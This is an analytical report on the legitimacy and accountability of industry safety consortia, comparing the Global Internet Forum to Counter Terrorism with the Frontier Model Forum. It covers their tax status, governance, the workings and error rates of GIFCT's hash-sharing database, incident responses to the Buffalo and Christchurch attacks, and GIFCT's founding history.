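# The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, the Frontier Model Forum and the legitimacy of industry safety consortia

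## The two consortia, and what legitimacy and accountability mean

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) and the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) are American nonprofits that technology companies founded to deal jointly with dangers connected with their own products. GIFCT works on terrorist use of online platforms, and the FMF works on severe risks from the most capable AI models. In both, competing firms supply the money and fill most or all of the seats on the governing board, and both present their work as a service to the public. Such bodies can be called industry safety consortia. They are attractive because the companies have data, engineers and access that regulators and universities usually lack. However, most of the people affected by a consortium's choices have no part in making them. GIFCT has faced this problem since 2017, and the FMF was founded only in 2023, so GIFCT's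 record may help show what the FMF will face.

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube established GIFCT in 2017. Its mission, according to its *About* page, is to prevent terrorists and violent extremists from exploiting digital platforms. Its central tool is a shared database of hashes, which are short codes computed from an image, video or text. The hashes let one company recognise copies of material that another has flagged without the two exchanging the file. After the terrorist attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the founders turned the partnership into a separate nonprofit. GIFCT (2026) counted 44 member companies in November 2026, and GIFCT (2025) counted more than 35 a year earlier. The organisation is small for its reach, with 13 employees and revenue of about $3.3 million in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Global Internet Forum To Counter Terrorism*, a profile drawn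 from tax records.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the FMF on 26 July 2023, in a statement that Longterm Wiki (2023) reproduces. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the FMF's list of announcements. The latest board roster, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), has one member from each of those six companies. The FMF concentrates on large threats to public safety from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and from advanced cyberattacks. For membership, a model counts as "frontier" if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least twelve months, so firms somewhat behind the very best can qualify. The FMF's revenue rose from $2 million in its 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, which is about as much money as GIFCT runs on, although the FMF has only a seventh as many members.

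### A charity and a business league

Both bodies are exempt from US federal income tax on their ordinary income, but under different paragraphs of section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code, which set different rules about whom each may serve.

GIFCT is a 501(c)(3), the category for charities. According to *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), an overview for the US Congress, such a body must operate exclusively for purposes on a statutory list, which includes charitable, scientific and educational purposes. It may not pass its net earnings to private individuals, and it must stay out of election campaigns. The FMF is a 501(c)(6), the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, or "business leagues" in the code's older phrase. The IRS, the US tax authority, expects a business league to promote a common business interest and to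 improve conditions for a whole line of business, which normally means an entire industry. A business league may not pay out profits either.

A charity is exempt from tax because it serves a public purpose, and a business league because it serves an industry's interest. A business league may also benefit the public, and the FMF says it does so in AI safety and security. But the companies made that commitment themselves, and the FMF's tax status does not require them to keep it. GIFCT's charity status restricts what it may do with its money but gives outsiders no vote on how it is spent.

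The rules on lobbying differ more sharply. A business league may lobby without limit if the lobbying furthers its tax-exempt purpose, and Chung notes that a league that only lobbies can still qualify for the exemption. Members cannot deduct the share of their dues that pays for lobbying, and the league must either tell them what that share is or pay a tax on the lobbying spending.

Charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying. By default, the IRS weighs all the circumstances, including staff hours and money, and may withdraw a charity's tax exemption if attempts to influence legislation are a substantial part of its work. Most charities can instead choose a sliding scale of spending limits, described in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, with a maximum of $1 million a year. On that scale, a charity that spent $4.2 million in a year, as GIFCT did in 2023, could spend roughly $360,000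 of it on lobbying.

GIFCT cannot use the scale because it files its returns as a private foundation. Lucido's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism Inc*, another profile built on tax data, shows the same type of return for 2024. A private foundation is, roughly, a charity funded by a narrow set of sources, and Congress regulates private foundations more strictly than charities with broad public support. A private foundation owes a 20% tax on any lobbying expenditure, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the spending in time.

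The FMF says that it does not lobby, and its first tax return is consistent with that. In the copy hosted by the nonprofit-data site Siviq, the FMF answered yes to the question of whether it had made only in-house lobbying expenditures of $2,000 or less. But this is a policy, and the member companies could drop it at any time without endangering the FMF's tax exemption, whereas GIFCT would risk its exemption if it made the same change.

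Both bodies must file an annual return and make it public. The FMF's return for the year to June 2024 shows that it spent about $1 million, including $202,278 on lawyers and $165,105 on advertising. The two legal forms have different rules on disclosing donors. A private foundation must publish the names of its substantial donors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more in the year. A business league must keep such names on file but need not publish them or send them to the IRS. This difference matters less for the FMF, because its membership is public and members' fees are its declared source of income. However, its return reports $2 million in membership dues as a single sum, so the public cannot see how much each company pays.

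None of this covers the decisions that make either body worth debating. A tax return doesn't show which videos went into a database, or why six companies chose one threshold for a dangerous biological capability over another.

### Legitimacy

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), by Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, distinguishes two senses of "legitimacy" that are easily confused. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has. Ruling here means making rules and trying to secure compliance with them by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience.

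Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) takes the sociological view, defining legitimacy as a general perception that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms of its society. Suchman also observed that an organisation can stray far from those norms and remain legitimate because nobody notices. A secretive consortium may therefore be trusted more than it deserves, while a more open one may lose trust because people can see its ordinary faults. Opinion surveys and friendly statements from ministers are evidence of whether people believe a consortium is legitimate, but only indirect evidence of whether that belief is justified.

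One could object that these terms are too strong for voluntary associations. GIFCT doesn't order companies to delete anything; each member decides what to do when a post matches a hash. The FMF publishes recommended practices. Buchanan and Keohane had bodies like the World Trade Organization in mind, whereas members can leave a trade association they dislike. I think the objection is about half right. It is strong for the FMF as it stands, although advice from the leading developers can become the standard by which others judge them. It is weaker for GIFCT, because one shared entry can lead several services to remove a video by someone who never joined GIFCT and cannot leave it. It seems sensible to demand more legitimacy from bodies with more power, so that one that could bind its members or shut a competitor out of the market would have to meet a much stricter standard than one that publishes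 guidance.

Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999), which is about the European Union, distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the participation of the governed, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems effectively. Vivien Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from the process between the two and depends on whether officials work competently and openly, answer for what they do and listen to the groups concerned. For a consortium, input legitimacy depends on who holds seats and votes. Throughput legitimacy depends on things such as published criteria, records of decisions and a way to complain. Output legitimacy depends on how much the consortium reduces harm, less any damage it does, such as the removal of lawful speech.

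Consortia tend to base their legitimacy on output, because they have no electorate and their best argument is that they can get something done. Schmidt's account allows for this, since good results can make up for limited participation and vice versa. Throughput differs in that account because good procedure adds little legitimacy, while closed or corrupt procedure can undermine the legitimacy an institution has gained in other ways. Outsiders can also judge a consortium's results only if its process lets them see those results. If only members can verify them, outsiders have to take the claim to output legitimacy on trust.

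### Accountability

Accountability is narrower than legitimacy and easier to test for. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever has the standing to demand an account, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. His definition can easily be turned into three questions.

1. Must the body explain and justify its conduct to someone?
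2. Can that party question the body and pass judgement on it?
3. Can consequences follow?

All three answers have to be yes. Bovens did not count transparency, such as putting documents on a website, as accountability by itself, because no particular forum has to examine the documents. Asking outsiders for their views before a decision is consultation, and it becomes accountability only if they can later ask what happened to their advice. The consequences need not be formal penalties; bad publicity may be enough if the body has reason to fear it. The forum need not actually impose consequences, but for Bovens they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely passing on information.

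The test is useful only once we specify to whom the body answers, and for what. GIFCT and the FMF both pass comfortably where the IRS is concerned, since they must file with it, and it can query their filings and take away their exemption. But they answer to the IRS only for their finances and their conduct as tax-exempt bodies. They also answer to their member companies. A board of member representatives oversees the FMF's executive director, and GIFCT's *Governance* page describes a board of member companies too. It is therefore an exaggeration to call these organisations unaccountable, but only the IRS and the firms themselves have real power over them. A user, a victim of an attack or a member of the public living with the risks of AI has no comparable way to hold them to account. Buchanan and Keohane described part of this problem as narrow accountability, which offers no way to contest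 its terms, including who is entitled to an account.

### Three senses of "independent"

Consortia often answer such complaints by pointing to their independence, which can mean at least three things. *Legal independence* means that the organisation has its own legal personality, so it can hold property, employ people and sign contracts in its own name. *Financial independence* means that it has money its founders cannot withhold. *Independence of decision* means that its founders do not control its decisions.

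Suppose three ferry companies set up a nonprofit called Safe Crossings after a run of collisions. It has its own charter, bank account and director. Each company appoints one of the three board members and pays a third of the budget, a year at a time. The director proposes to publish every near miss with the name of the vessel. Two companies with poor records vote no, the third mentions that its payment is coming up for review, and the list is not published. Safe Crossings is fully independent in law but has no independence in its finances or decisions. A large endowment would give it financial security, but the companies would still control the board. Giving the votes to passengers and harbour masters would change who decides, but a company that disliked the outcome could still stop paying.

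GIFCT announced that it had become "an independent 501(c)(3)", with plans for an executive director and dedicated staff. This independence was legal, and its money still came from the industry. According to GIFCT (2022), the four founding companies had funded it since its establishment, and other members began to contribute in 2021. Adding contributors weakens any single company's hold on GIFCT but does not give it outside funding.

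Official forms can add to the confusion. On its first tax return, the FMF reported that four of its five voting board members were independent, but also that each voting member of the forum appoints one director. Both statements can be true because, under the form's definition, independent directors are in essence those who neither draw pay from the organisation nor do business with it. An executive employed by a member company can meet that definition.

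## How the shared database of terrorist content works and where it fails

GIFCT has most of its practical effect through its hash-sharing database. By the end of 2025, 23 named services had connected to it or were connecting, including Facebook, YouTube, Discord, Dropbox and Zoom. A mistaken entry can cause problems on any of them.

### One video, two companies

Suppose a moderator at a video-sharing site finds a gunman's recording of his own attack and decides that it breaks the site's rules. The site's software computes a hash of the file. Staff then check the video against GIFCT's taxonomy of material that members may enter in the database. If it fits, they upload the hash with a label, such as the type of behaviour or the particular attack. They do not upload the video or the account details of the person who posted it.

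A week later, someone uploads the same video to a file-hosting service that also belongs to GIFCT. The service computes a hash of the upload, compares it with the database and finds a match. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes a procedure in which a human reviewer at the service then confirms the match and applies the service's own policy, which may mean deleting the file or leaving it up. But GIFCT lets each member decide how to use the database, so how carefully a match is handled depends on the company.

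The file-hosting service cannot look at the video that the first company judged, because GIFCT keeps no copies and nobody can turn a hash back into a video. A member therefore learns what an entry stands for only when a matching file turns up on its own service. A busy reviewer may then assume from the match that somebody better informed has already made the decision.

If a member's reviewer thinks an entry is wrong, the member can leave feedback in the database, and the company that submitted the hash may then remove it. By the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes had any feedback, and nearly all of it agreed with the entry. Members choose which hashes to comment on, so the 2% is not a random sample and is only weak evidence that the entries are accurate.

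### Exact and perceptual hashes

An exact, or cryptographic, hash depends on every bit of a file. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so false matches are hardly a concern. But changing a single bit prevents a match (McKeown and Buchanan, 2022, *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*). Many services save every uploaded picture in another format, which changes far more than one bit.

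A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks. PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) released openly in 2019, is a good example because outsiders have tested it. According to a description on pkg.go.dev, a directory of software packages, the program shrinks the image, converts it to greyscale and blurs it down to a grid of 64 by 64 points. A mathematical transform then summarises the broad pattern of light and dark in 256 numbers. Numbers above the median become 1s and the rest become 0s, which gives a hash of 256 bits.

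To compare two hashes, a computer counts the positions at which they differ, a count known as the Hamming distance. A threshold sets how many differences still count as a match. Here is an invented example with only eight bits:

| Picture | Hash | Bits that differ from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10110010 | 0 |
| Copy saved in another format | 10110110 | 1 |
| Cropped copy | 00110111 | 3 |
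| Unrelated picture | 11010111 | 4 |

With a threshold of one, the system recognises the re-saved copy but misses the cropped one. Raising the threshold to three catches both, but it also increases false matches. Of the 256 possible eight-bit hashes, 9 lie within one bit of the original and 93 lie within three, so a picture with a random hash would match by accident 3.5% of the time at a threshold of one and 36% of the time at a threshold of three.

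Longer hashes make this trade-off much less severe. Two random 256-bit hashes differ by 128 bits on average. PDQ's documentation recommends treating a difference of 31 bits or fewer as a match, while *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019) uses 30. If every bit were an independent coin toss, the chance of two unrelated images differing by 31 bits or fewer would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion.

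Dalins and colleagues, from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested how well PDQ recognises altered copies, using 225,887 images from police investigations. It matched 99.96% of copies in a changed file format, and most copies with a short text added also stayed well inside the threshold. But PDQ missed just over half of the copies with a large opaque logo added. Trimming less than 5% of an image was enough to push the distance past the threshold, and after a trim of about 20% the copy looked almost like an unrelated picture to PDQ. Rotating an image by more than about five degrees had a similar effect.

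The researchers also tested TMK+PDQF, Facebook's tool for video, and found that adding a five-second title screen to the start of a video made the tool much worse at recognising the rest. Edits like this are an easy way to try to get a known video past such a system, and members respond by hashing each new variant they find. This helps explain why the GIFCT database holds about six hashes for every distinct item.

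### How false matches add up

Dalins and colleagues found that within one genre of image, some bits of the hash lean towards 1 or towards 0 because pictures of the same kind share a layout. Propaganda with a standard logo and frame might well show the same bias. Algorithms also differ in how well they separate unrelated images. McKeown and Buchanan tested several on a million photographs from Flickr. PDQ kept unrelated images well apart, whereas Wavehash gave 5,527 images the same hash.

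Loosening the threshold to catch heavily altered copies can also cause harmless images to match, even with a good algorithm. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) set PDQ's threshold at 32.5% of the bits, or about 83 out of 256, and 1% of harmless images produced a match. That threshold is far looser than the recommended setting, and the result does not measure GIFCT members' actual error rates.

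On a big platform, even a small rate produces large numbers. Suppose users upload 100 million images a day, 300 of them are real copies of terrorist material, and the system catches all 300. The figures in this example are invented, except for the 1% rate.

| False matches per harmless upload | False matches per day | Share of all matches that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 25% |
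| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 99.97% |

If a system wrongly flags one harmless upload in 100,000, about three-quarters of its alarms would be false, because terrorist material is so rare among the uploads. Human reviewers could check 1,300 alarms a day, but not a million. The size of the database also matters because the software compares every upload with every entry. With 2.4 million hashes, achieving the best rate in the table requires fewer than one in two trillion comparisons to go wrong.

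An accurate match can still lead to a bad decision, because a news programme and a supporter of the attacker may show the same ten seconds of footage, and both clips will match. After the Buffalo shooting in 2022, GIFCT (2022) noted that members were reviewing copies shared "in a range of contexts". Only the company that finds the match can see the caption and the account behind it. If that company removes a news report, the mistake is in its review, and correcting the database would not prevent it.

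### What may enter the database

At first, members could add to the database only images and videos from groups and people on one UN Security Council sanctions list, which covers Al-Qaida, Islamic State and their associates. Companies that disagreed about the meaning of "terrorism" could still agree to use a list that someone else had drawn up. But the list left out all other terrorists, including the white supremacist gunman who attacked Christchurch.

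On the day of the Christchurch attack in March 2019, the companies created a separate label in the database for the attacker's video. They then widened the database's rules to cover attackers who livestream or record their own violence, whatever their ideology. In 2021 GIFCT announced that it would add attackers' manifestos in PDF form, publications carrying a terrorist group's branding, and links to terrorist material identified by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps smaller platforms. GIFCT said in its annual report for 2022 that it had begun hashing manifestos and links that year.

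GIFCT no longer follows any single government list. An entry can qualify if it is linked to the UN list, shows certain behaviour, or relates to an attack for which GIFCT has opened hash sharing. GIFCT says it set the thresholds where members broadly agreed and took advice from outside experts.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, some 123,500 more than a year before. They represented roughly 408,000 distinct items: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. GIFCT also reported about 408,000 distinct items for 2024, so most of the growth in 2025 seems to have come from new variants of known material, unless members removed old items about as fast as they added new ones. Only about one item in 2,000 is a text, so the addition of manifestos has hardly changed what the database contains.

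The labels by behaviour probably matter more. About 92% of hashes carry one, and they divide as follows:

| Behaviour | Share of hashes with a behavioural label |
|---|---|
| Glorifying terrorist acts | 75.62% |
| Graphic violence connected with an attack | 16.02% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 6.29% |
| Imminent and credible threats | 2.07% |

Glorification is by far the largest category, and it requires a good deal of judgement. A moderator can usually see whether a video shows a killing, but deciding whether a song, poster or tribute glorifies the killer depends on language, irony and local politics, and two careful people may disagree. Basing the rules on behaviour instead of a list closed a serious gap, since the old rules would not have covered the Christchurch video, but it also made the database's contents depend more on the opinions of individual companies.

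### The Buffalo shooting

GIFCT also runs an incident response framework for emergencies. Its members built the framework after the Christchurch attack, when copies of the attacker's video spread faster than companies could remove them. In 2022 the highest of its three levels was the Content Incident Protocol. According to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2022), a debrief on the Buffalo shooting, an attack had to meet four conditions to reach that level. It had to be an ongoing terrorist or mass-violence event, and the attacker or an accomplice had to have livestreamed or recorded it. The video had to show murder or attempted murder, and it had to be on a member's platform or so widely available that it would inevitably spread there.

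On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and livestreamed the attack. The attack began at 2:30 p.m., according to ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, and GIFCT activated the protocol two hours and 22 minutes later, at 4:52 p.m. In its debrief, GIFCT credits no single company with raising the alarm. Its staff and members were already sharing information about the shooting and waiting to see whether it met the protocol's conditions.

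GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol* explains that activation also required a formal decision. GIFCT reserves such decisions for its Operating Board, the company representatives who govern it. GIFCT then alerted all its members, the US government and its Independent Advisory Committee, and members could start sharing hashes of the video, of stills from it and of pictures or video featuring the gunman's manifesto.

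Companies could remove the video from their own services before 4:52 p.m. The delay held back only the sharing of hashes under the emergency rules, but this still mattered because later copies are made from early ones. Lack of practice probably does not explain the delay, since GIFCT had rehearsed this scenario with its members four days earlier. Part of the delay comes from the conditions for using the emergency rules, because someone has to establish who filmed a video and what it shows. Applying the rules sooner would risk adding hashes of bystanders' footage or of a video of another event to the database.

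GIFCT ended the activation at 6:31 p.m. the next day, nearly 26 hours after it began. In that time members added about 870 "visually distinct items", roughly 740 images and 130 videos. Each item is a cluster of hashes for images or videos that look identical or nearly so. By the end of 2025, 46,280 hashes carried the Buffalo label, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the later one counts individual hashes and the earlier one counts clusters. GIFCT also cautions that the number of items does not measure how many people saw the footage or how often users uploaded it.

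The 2021 additions would have helped, but GIFCT had not yet put them into operation. Members could not hash the manifesto as a PDF or share links to copies of the video hosted on services outside GIFCT, so the system failed for that material before any matching could take place.

Opinions differ on how well the response worked. Paul Ash told New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2022), that the Buffalo video had not gone "viral" as the Christchurch one had, and he gave GIFCT's quick activation part of the credit. Ash co-ordinated the country's part in the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and companies on terrorist content. Yet ADL found direct footage of the attack on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram, all owned by founding members of GIFCT. Both can be right, since a video may reach far fewer people than an earlier one and still be easy to find. It is harder to say how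 much of the difference GIFCT made, because Ash was speaking for a programme that supported these tools and companies had also improved their own detection since 2019.

GIFCT replaced the three levels in September 2025. Only one of the new activation types, the Perpetrator Content Incident, opens the database to hashes from a particular attack, and it too requires a decision by the Operating Board. The other two are for sharing information, either about attackers with a large online presence or about events that are still unclear. GIFCT's running list, *Incident Response Activity*, shows seven Perpetrator Content Incidents between January and early October 2026. In all of 2025, GIFCT opened hash sharing for two attacks. The list is not a perfect record, though, because it omits activations for 2024 events in Mumbai and Aleppo that GIFCT counted in its report for that year.

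The number of hashes varies widely between attacks. The killing of a man in Udaipur, India, in June 2022 accounts for 119,764, more than the Christchurch attack, while a livestreamed shooting at a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2023 accounts for three. A low number could mean that companies stopped the video early or that few of them contributed hashes.

### Two known errors

Some hashes in the database matched a music video by the British pop singer Rick Astley. A company had probably hashed the wrong file, or one that mixed the music video with something else, although the hash of a real terrorist video could also have happened to resemble that of the song. Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" is used in a long-running internet prank in which people disguise a link to it as something more interesting, so it could easily end up among files labelled as footage of an attack.

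A mixed file can cause trouble even when the moderator has judged it correctly. Video PDQ, a tool that Meta publishes, decides whether two videos match by counting the similar frames they share. If a propaganda clip contains a long stretch of a music video, its hash may also match the innocent original. The error would then have occurred when the first company computed the hash. If somebody picked the wrong file, the error occurred earlier, during that company's review. In either case the comparison worked as designed, and a stricter threshold would not have helped. A reviewer at the second company would have recognized Astley at once, but might not have recognized an obscure song in a language they don't speak.

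The other known problem is old entries. After members audited their hashes in 2022, the database held 2.1 million, down about 9% from 2.3 million some 18 months earlier. Members kept adding new hashes during that time, so they must have removed more than 200,000.

Not all of the removed hashes were mistakes. In its latest report, GIFCT gives several reasons why a member may remove a hash. The material may not fit the taxonomy, usually because the company that first checked and labelled it made an error. Another member's feedback may have prompted a review. Terrorist groups may have changed how they use the content, so that an entry that was once correct no longer is. Or the company may have deleted its own copy of the material, as privacy law can require, and can no longer check what the hash represents. In that case, the entry may have been accurate. GIFCT does not say in its reports for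 2024 and 2025 how many removals fall under each reason, and only GIFCT and its members can open the database to find out.

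## How a company partnership became a nonprofit, 2016 to 2020

GIFCT's four founding companies announced the hash database in December 2016, six months before they formed GIFCT. Governments pressed the companies at each stage, from the database to the nonprofit.

### The database and the Forum

In December 2015 the European Commission launched the EU Internet Forum, which brought ministers, officials and internet companies together to discuss terrorist material online. In *Fighting Terror with Tech*, Fink and Saltman (2025) recall that company representatives began comparing notes during the coffee breaks of such meetings. Both now hold senior posts at GIFCT, Fink as its executive director.

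The companies already used shared databases to find images of child sexual abuse, but they hesitated to build one for terrorism. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek writes in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that executives worried that people disagree about who is a terrorist, and that governments would want access to any central database of terrorist images. Douek says the companies changed their minds because the public turned against them and European officials threatened legislation after attacks in Paris and Brussels.

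In November 2016 the threat of legislation was still fairly mild. In *EU Internet Forum* (2016), a note for EU governments, the Council of the European Union asked the governments whether they saw a "pressing need for legislation", given that companies already complied with most requests. The results it listed as planned for a ministerial meeting on 8 December included a joint platform with industry for handling referrals, in which an authority flags material for a company to review.

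The four companies announced their database on 5 December and presented it at that meeting. The terms in their joint statement, Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, partly addressed the executives' fears. Each participating company would choose which hashes to add. It would judge matches by its own policies, as members still do, and continue to run its own appeals and review government requests. Facebook hosted the database, according to RFE/RL's *Social-Media Giants Team Up To Curb Terrorist Content* (2016).

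Governments put much stronger pressure on the companies in 2017. In March the British Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, called them to a meeting and urged them to take the lead, she recalled in the Home Office's *Social media companies to form a Forum to Counter Terrorism* (2017). In May the leaders of the G7 agreed that there should be an industry-led forum. On 13 June Britain and France said they would press firms to set it up urgently and would explore making companies legally liable, possibly with fines, for failing to remove content, according to the UK government's *UK and France announce joint campaign to tackle online radicalisation* (2017). Ten days later the heads of the EU's governments, meeting as the European Council (2017), wrote that they expected industry to establish "an Industry Forum" and that EU legislation should complement it "if necessary".

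The companies announced GIFCT three days later, on 26 June. In the version Microsoft (2017) posted, they said the new forum built on the EU Internet Forum, talks with the British and other governments, and the conclusions of the G7 and the European Council. The EU's commissioner for home affairs welcomed GIFCT the next day. In *Remarks by Commissioner Avramopoulos at the Senior Officials meeting* (2017), he called the EU Internet Forum the model for the global one and said he still preferred voluntary cooperation to tough legislation.

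At this stage GIFCT was a joint programme through which the companies planned to improve the database, pay for research and help smaller firms deal with terrorist material, partly through a project with the UN Security Council's counter-terrorism directorate. The founders took turns chairing it. Two years later GIFCT had only one member besides its founders, Dropbox, although 15 companies shared hashes, as a Twitter executive told Congress (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Examining Social Media Companies' Efforts to Counter On-Line Terror Content and Misinformation*, 2020).

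### Christchurch

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. A Facebook executive told the same hearing that fewer than 200 people watched it live. Copies spread much more widely, and Facebook removed about 1.5 million uploads of the video in the first 24 hours, including about 300,000 that it had failed to block at upload. Fink and Saltman report that within 48 hours the shared database held more than 800 visually distinct versions.

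New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris on 15 May. Seventeen governments and eight companies supported it at the start. In the Call, the companies promised to coordinate better, "for instance by investing in and expanding the GIFCT". They and the governments also promised to develop a rapid joint response to attacks, which might need a shared crisis protocol. The governments kept regulation as an option.

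Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter published a nine-step plan the same day. According to Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content* (2019), one step was a crisis protocol with incident management teams. Neither the Call nor the plan included a commitment to make GIFCT a separate organisation.

Criticism in Washington was closer to the reform that followed. At a briefing on 27 March, the four founders could not tell members of Congress what resources they devoted to counterterrorism. Max Rose, the New York Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on counterterrorism, then demanded their budgets. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Artificial Intelligence and Counterterrorism* (2020) records a hearing on 25 June at which Rose called GIFCT "a joke" because it had no full-time employee and no premises. He said much smaller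 associations had dedicated far more resources.

### The new organisation

On 23 September 2019, during the UN General Assembly in New York, Ardern announced the reform beside Sheryl Sandberg, who was Facebook's chief operating officer and GIFCT's chair at the time. GIFCT (2019) said it would become "an independent organization" with the following structure:

- an executive director, with staff for technology, counterterrorism and operations
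- an "industry-led" Operating Board to govern it
- an Independent Advisory Committee of civil society, government and intergovernmental members, with a chair from outside government
- working groups on particular projects, and a wider forum where interested people could hear news and give feedback

GIFCT also adopted its present mission statement, which suits a charity better because it covers digital platforms in general. In 2017 the founders had spoken only of making their own consumer services hostile to terrorists.

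Some reports made the new body sound more independent than the plan did. The World Economic Forum's *New watchdog funded by tech giants will fight against online extremism* called it an "independent watchdog", although it also said that company representatives would make up the board and the four founders would fund it. WRAL TechWire reported that the board would also choose the executive director. Amazon, LinkedIn and WhatsApp joined GIFCT that day. Microsoft and Facebook, two of the founders, already owned LinkedIn and WhatsApp respectively.

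Within months GIFCT had registered as a charity in the United States and begun looking for a director. On 23 June 2020 it named Nicholas Rasmussen (GIFCT, 2020), who had run the US National Counterterrorism Center under Presidents Obama and Trump and had earlier worked on counterterrorism at the White House. He knew the officials and agencies that GIFCT would need to reach during an attack. People who feared government influence over what platforms remove had less reason to welcome the choice.

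GIFCT announced the first 21 members of the advisory committee on the same day. Seven represented the governments of Canada, France, Ghana, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Commission and the UN counter-terrorism directorate each held one seat. The other 12 members came from outside government, half of them from universities and the rest from organizations such as the Hewlett Foundation and Inclusive Aotearoa Collective, a New Zealand community group. The committee first met two days after GIFCT announced Rasmussen's appointment, so it had no part in choosing him.

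### What changed and what did not

| | Partnership, 2017 | Nonprofit, mid-2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Voluntary consortium | US charity |
| Daily management | The companies, with a rotating chair | Full-time executive director |
| Place for outsiders | Workshops and joint projects | Standing advisory committee, without a vote |
| Control | The four founders | A board of the four founders |
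| Money | The four founders | The four founders |
| Database entries | Whatever member companies chose to add | Whatever member companies chose to add |

The first three changes had practical value. Full-time GIFCT staff can prepare for an attack when the member companies are busy. They can also assess applicants, which companies had done under the partnership. A small platform might reasonably dislike having a larger competitor inspect its policies. Civil society groups, which had previously taken part in events and projects, now had regular access to the people in charge.

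These changes gave outsiders no power over decisions. The four founding companies became the Operating Board, and their representatives set up the advisory committee. The board later added seats for other member companies. The founding companies also ran several of the largest services connected to the database. If they had left in 2020, GIFCT would have lost its entire board and its income, and smaller companies would have had much less reason to join.

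### Why the companies did it

GIFCT's leaders explain the reform mainly by the need to act in a crisis. Fink and Saltman write that GIFCT had to coordinate responses to attacks around the world while taking in more companies, and that four firms could no longer manage this by themselves. Ardern made a similar argument in 2019, when she wanted a "civil defense style mechanism", as CNN quoted her, that would be as ready for an attack like Christchurch as emergency services are for fires and floods. European officials saw the same need, and the EU Internet Forum adopted its own crisis protocol that October.

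However, the companies could already do a lot together in an emergency. They had shared hundreds of hashes within two days of the Christchurch attack and introduced the Content Incident Protocol by September 2019. In October, a gunman livestreamed an attack in Halle, Germany. Douek notes that GIFCT's increased capacity received credit for stopping the video from going viral. GIFCT did not have a full-time director until eight months later. The need for a crisis response therefore explains the new procedures and staff better than it explains the separate charity. The growing number of applicants better explains the charity.

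The other explanation is that the companies wanted to head off regulation. This fits GIFCT's founding in 2017 very well. Governments had asked for an industry forum, threatened legal liability and fines, and got one within two weeks of that threat. Douek concludes that the European threats "led directly" to it. The companies also had their own reasons to cooperate, because Islamic State's recruiters moved between platforms and no company could follow them alone. But the companies had known this for some time and still hesitated over a shared database.

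The evidence is weaker for the 2019 reform. The Christchurch Call was voluntary, and Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Committee on Homeland Security, told the companies in June 2019 that "we are not trying to regulate companies". If the companies hoped to avoid a European law, they failed, since the Commission had already proposed a regulation on terrorist content in 2018 and the EU adopted it in 2021.

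The regulation may even have helped GIFCT. In slides from April 2021, Douek cited the regulation as an example of rules that make GIFCT "effectively mandatory", presumably because a company that must remove material quickly needs a shared database more. The companies may still have hoped for milder rules, in Europe or elsewhere, and they had reputations to repair. Firms rarely admit to such motives, so the evidence for them is mostly the timing.

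The threat of legislation probably explains why GIFCT exists, and the Christchurch attack, together with the embarrassment in Congress, probably explains why it acquired staff and a role in emergencies. Both explanations are consistent with the founders keeping control. In 2017 the European Council asked for a forum and better tools for removing content, and in 2019 the governments behind the Christchurch Call asked for investment and faster coordination. Neither asked the companies to share their votes, so the companies could satisfy most of what governments wanted without giving any up.

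### Governments as critics and advisers

Several of the governments that had pressed for these changes then joined the body that advises GIFCT. Britain and France had demanded a forum in 2017, New Zealand had led the campaign after Christchurch, and the European Commission had been pressing the companies since 2015. All four had seats on the advisory body by June 2020, as did the US National Security Council, although the Trump administration had declined to sign the Christchurch Call.

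Governments had good reasons to take the seats. Police may learn of an attack before the platforms do, and in Christchurch the police alerted Facebook to the livestream. Officials on the committee could also see more of GIFCT's work than they could from outside. And governments that joined kept their main power over the companies, which was to legislate, as the EU did with its 2021 regulation.

But New Zealand had promoted the reform and was helping to advise the resulting organization, so it had an interest in calling the reform a success when its official praised the Buffalo response. In early 2020, before the committee first met, Douek had warned that this kind of cooperation "lessens public pressure without increasing public accountability".

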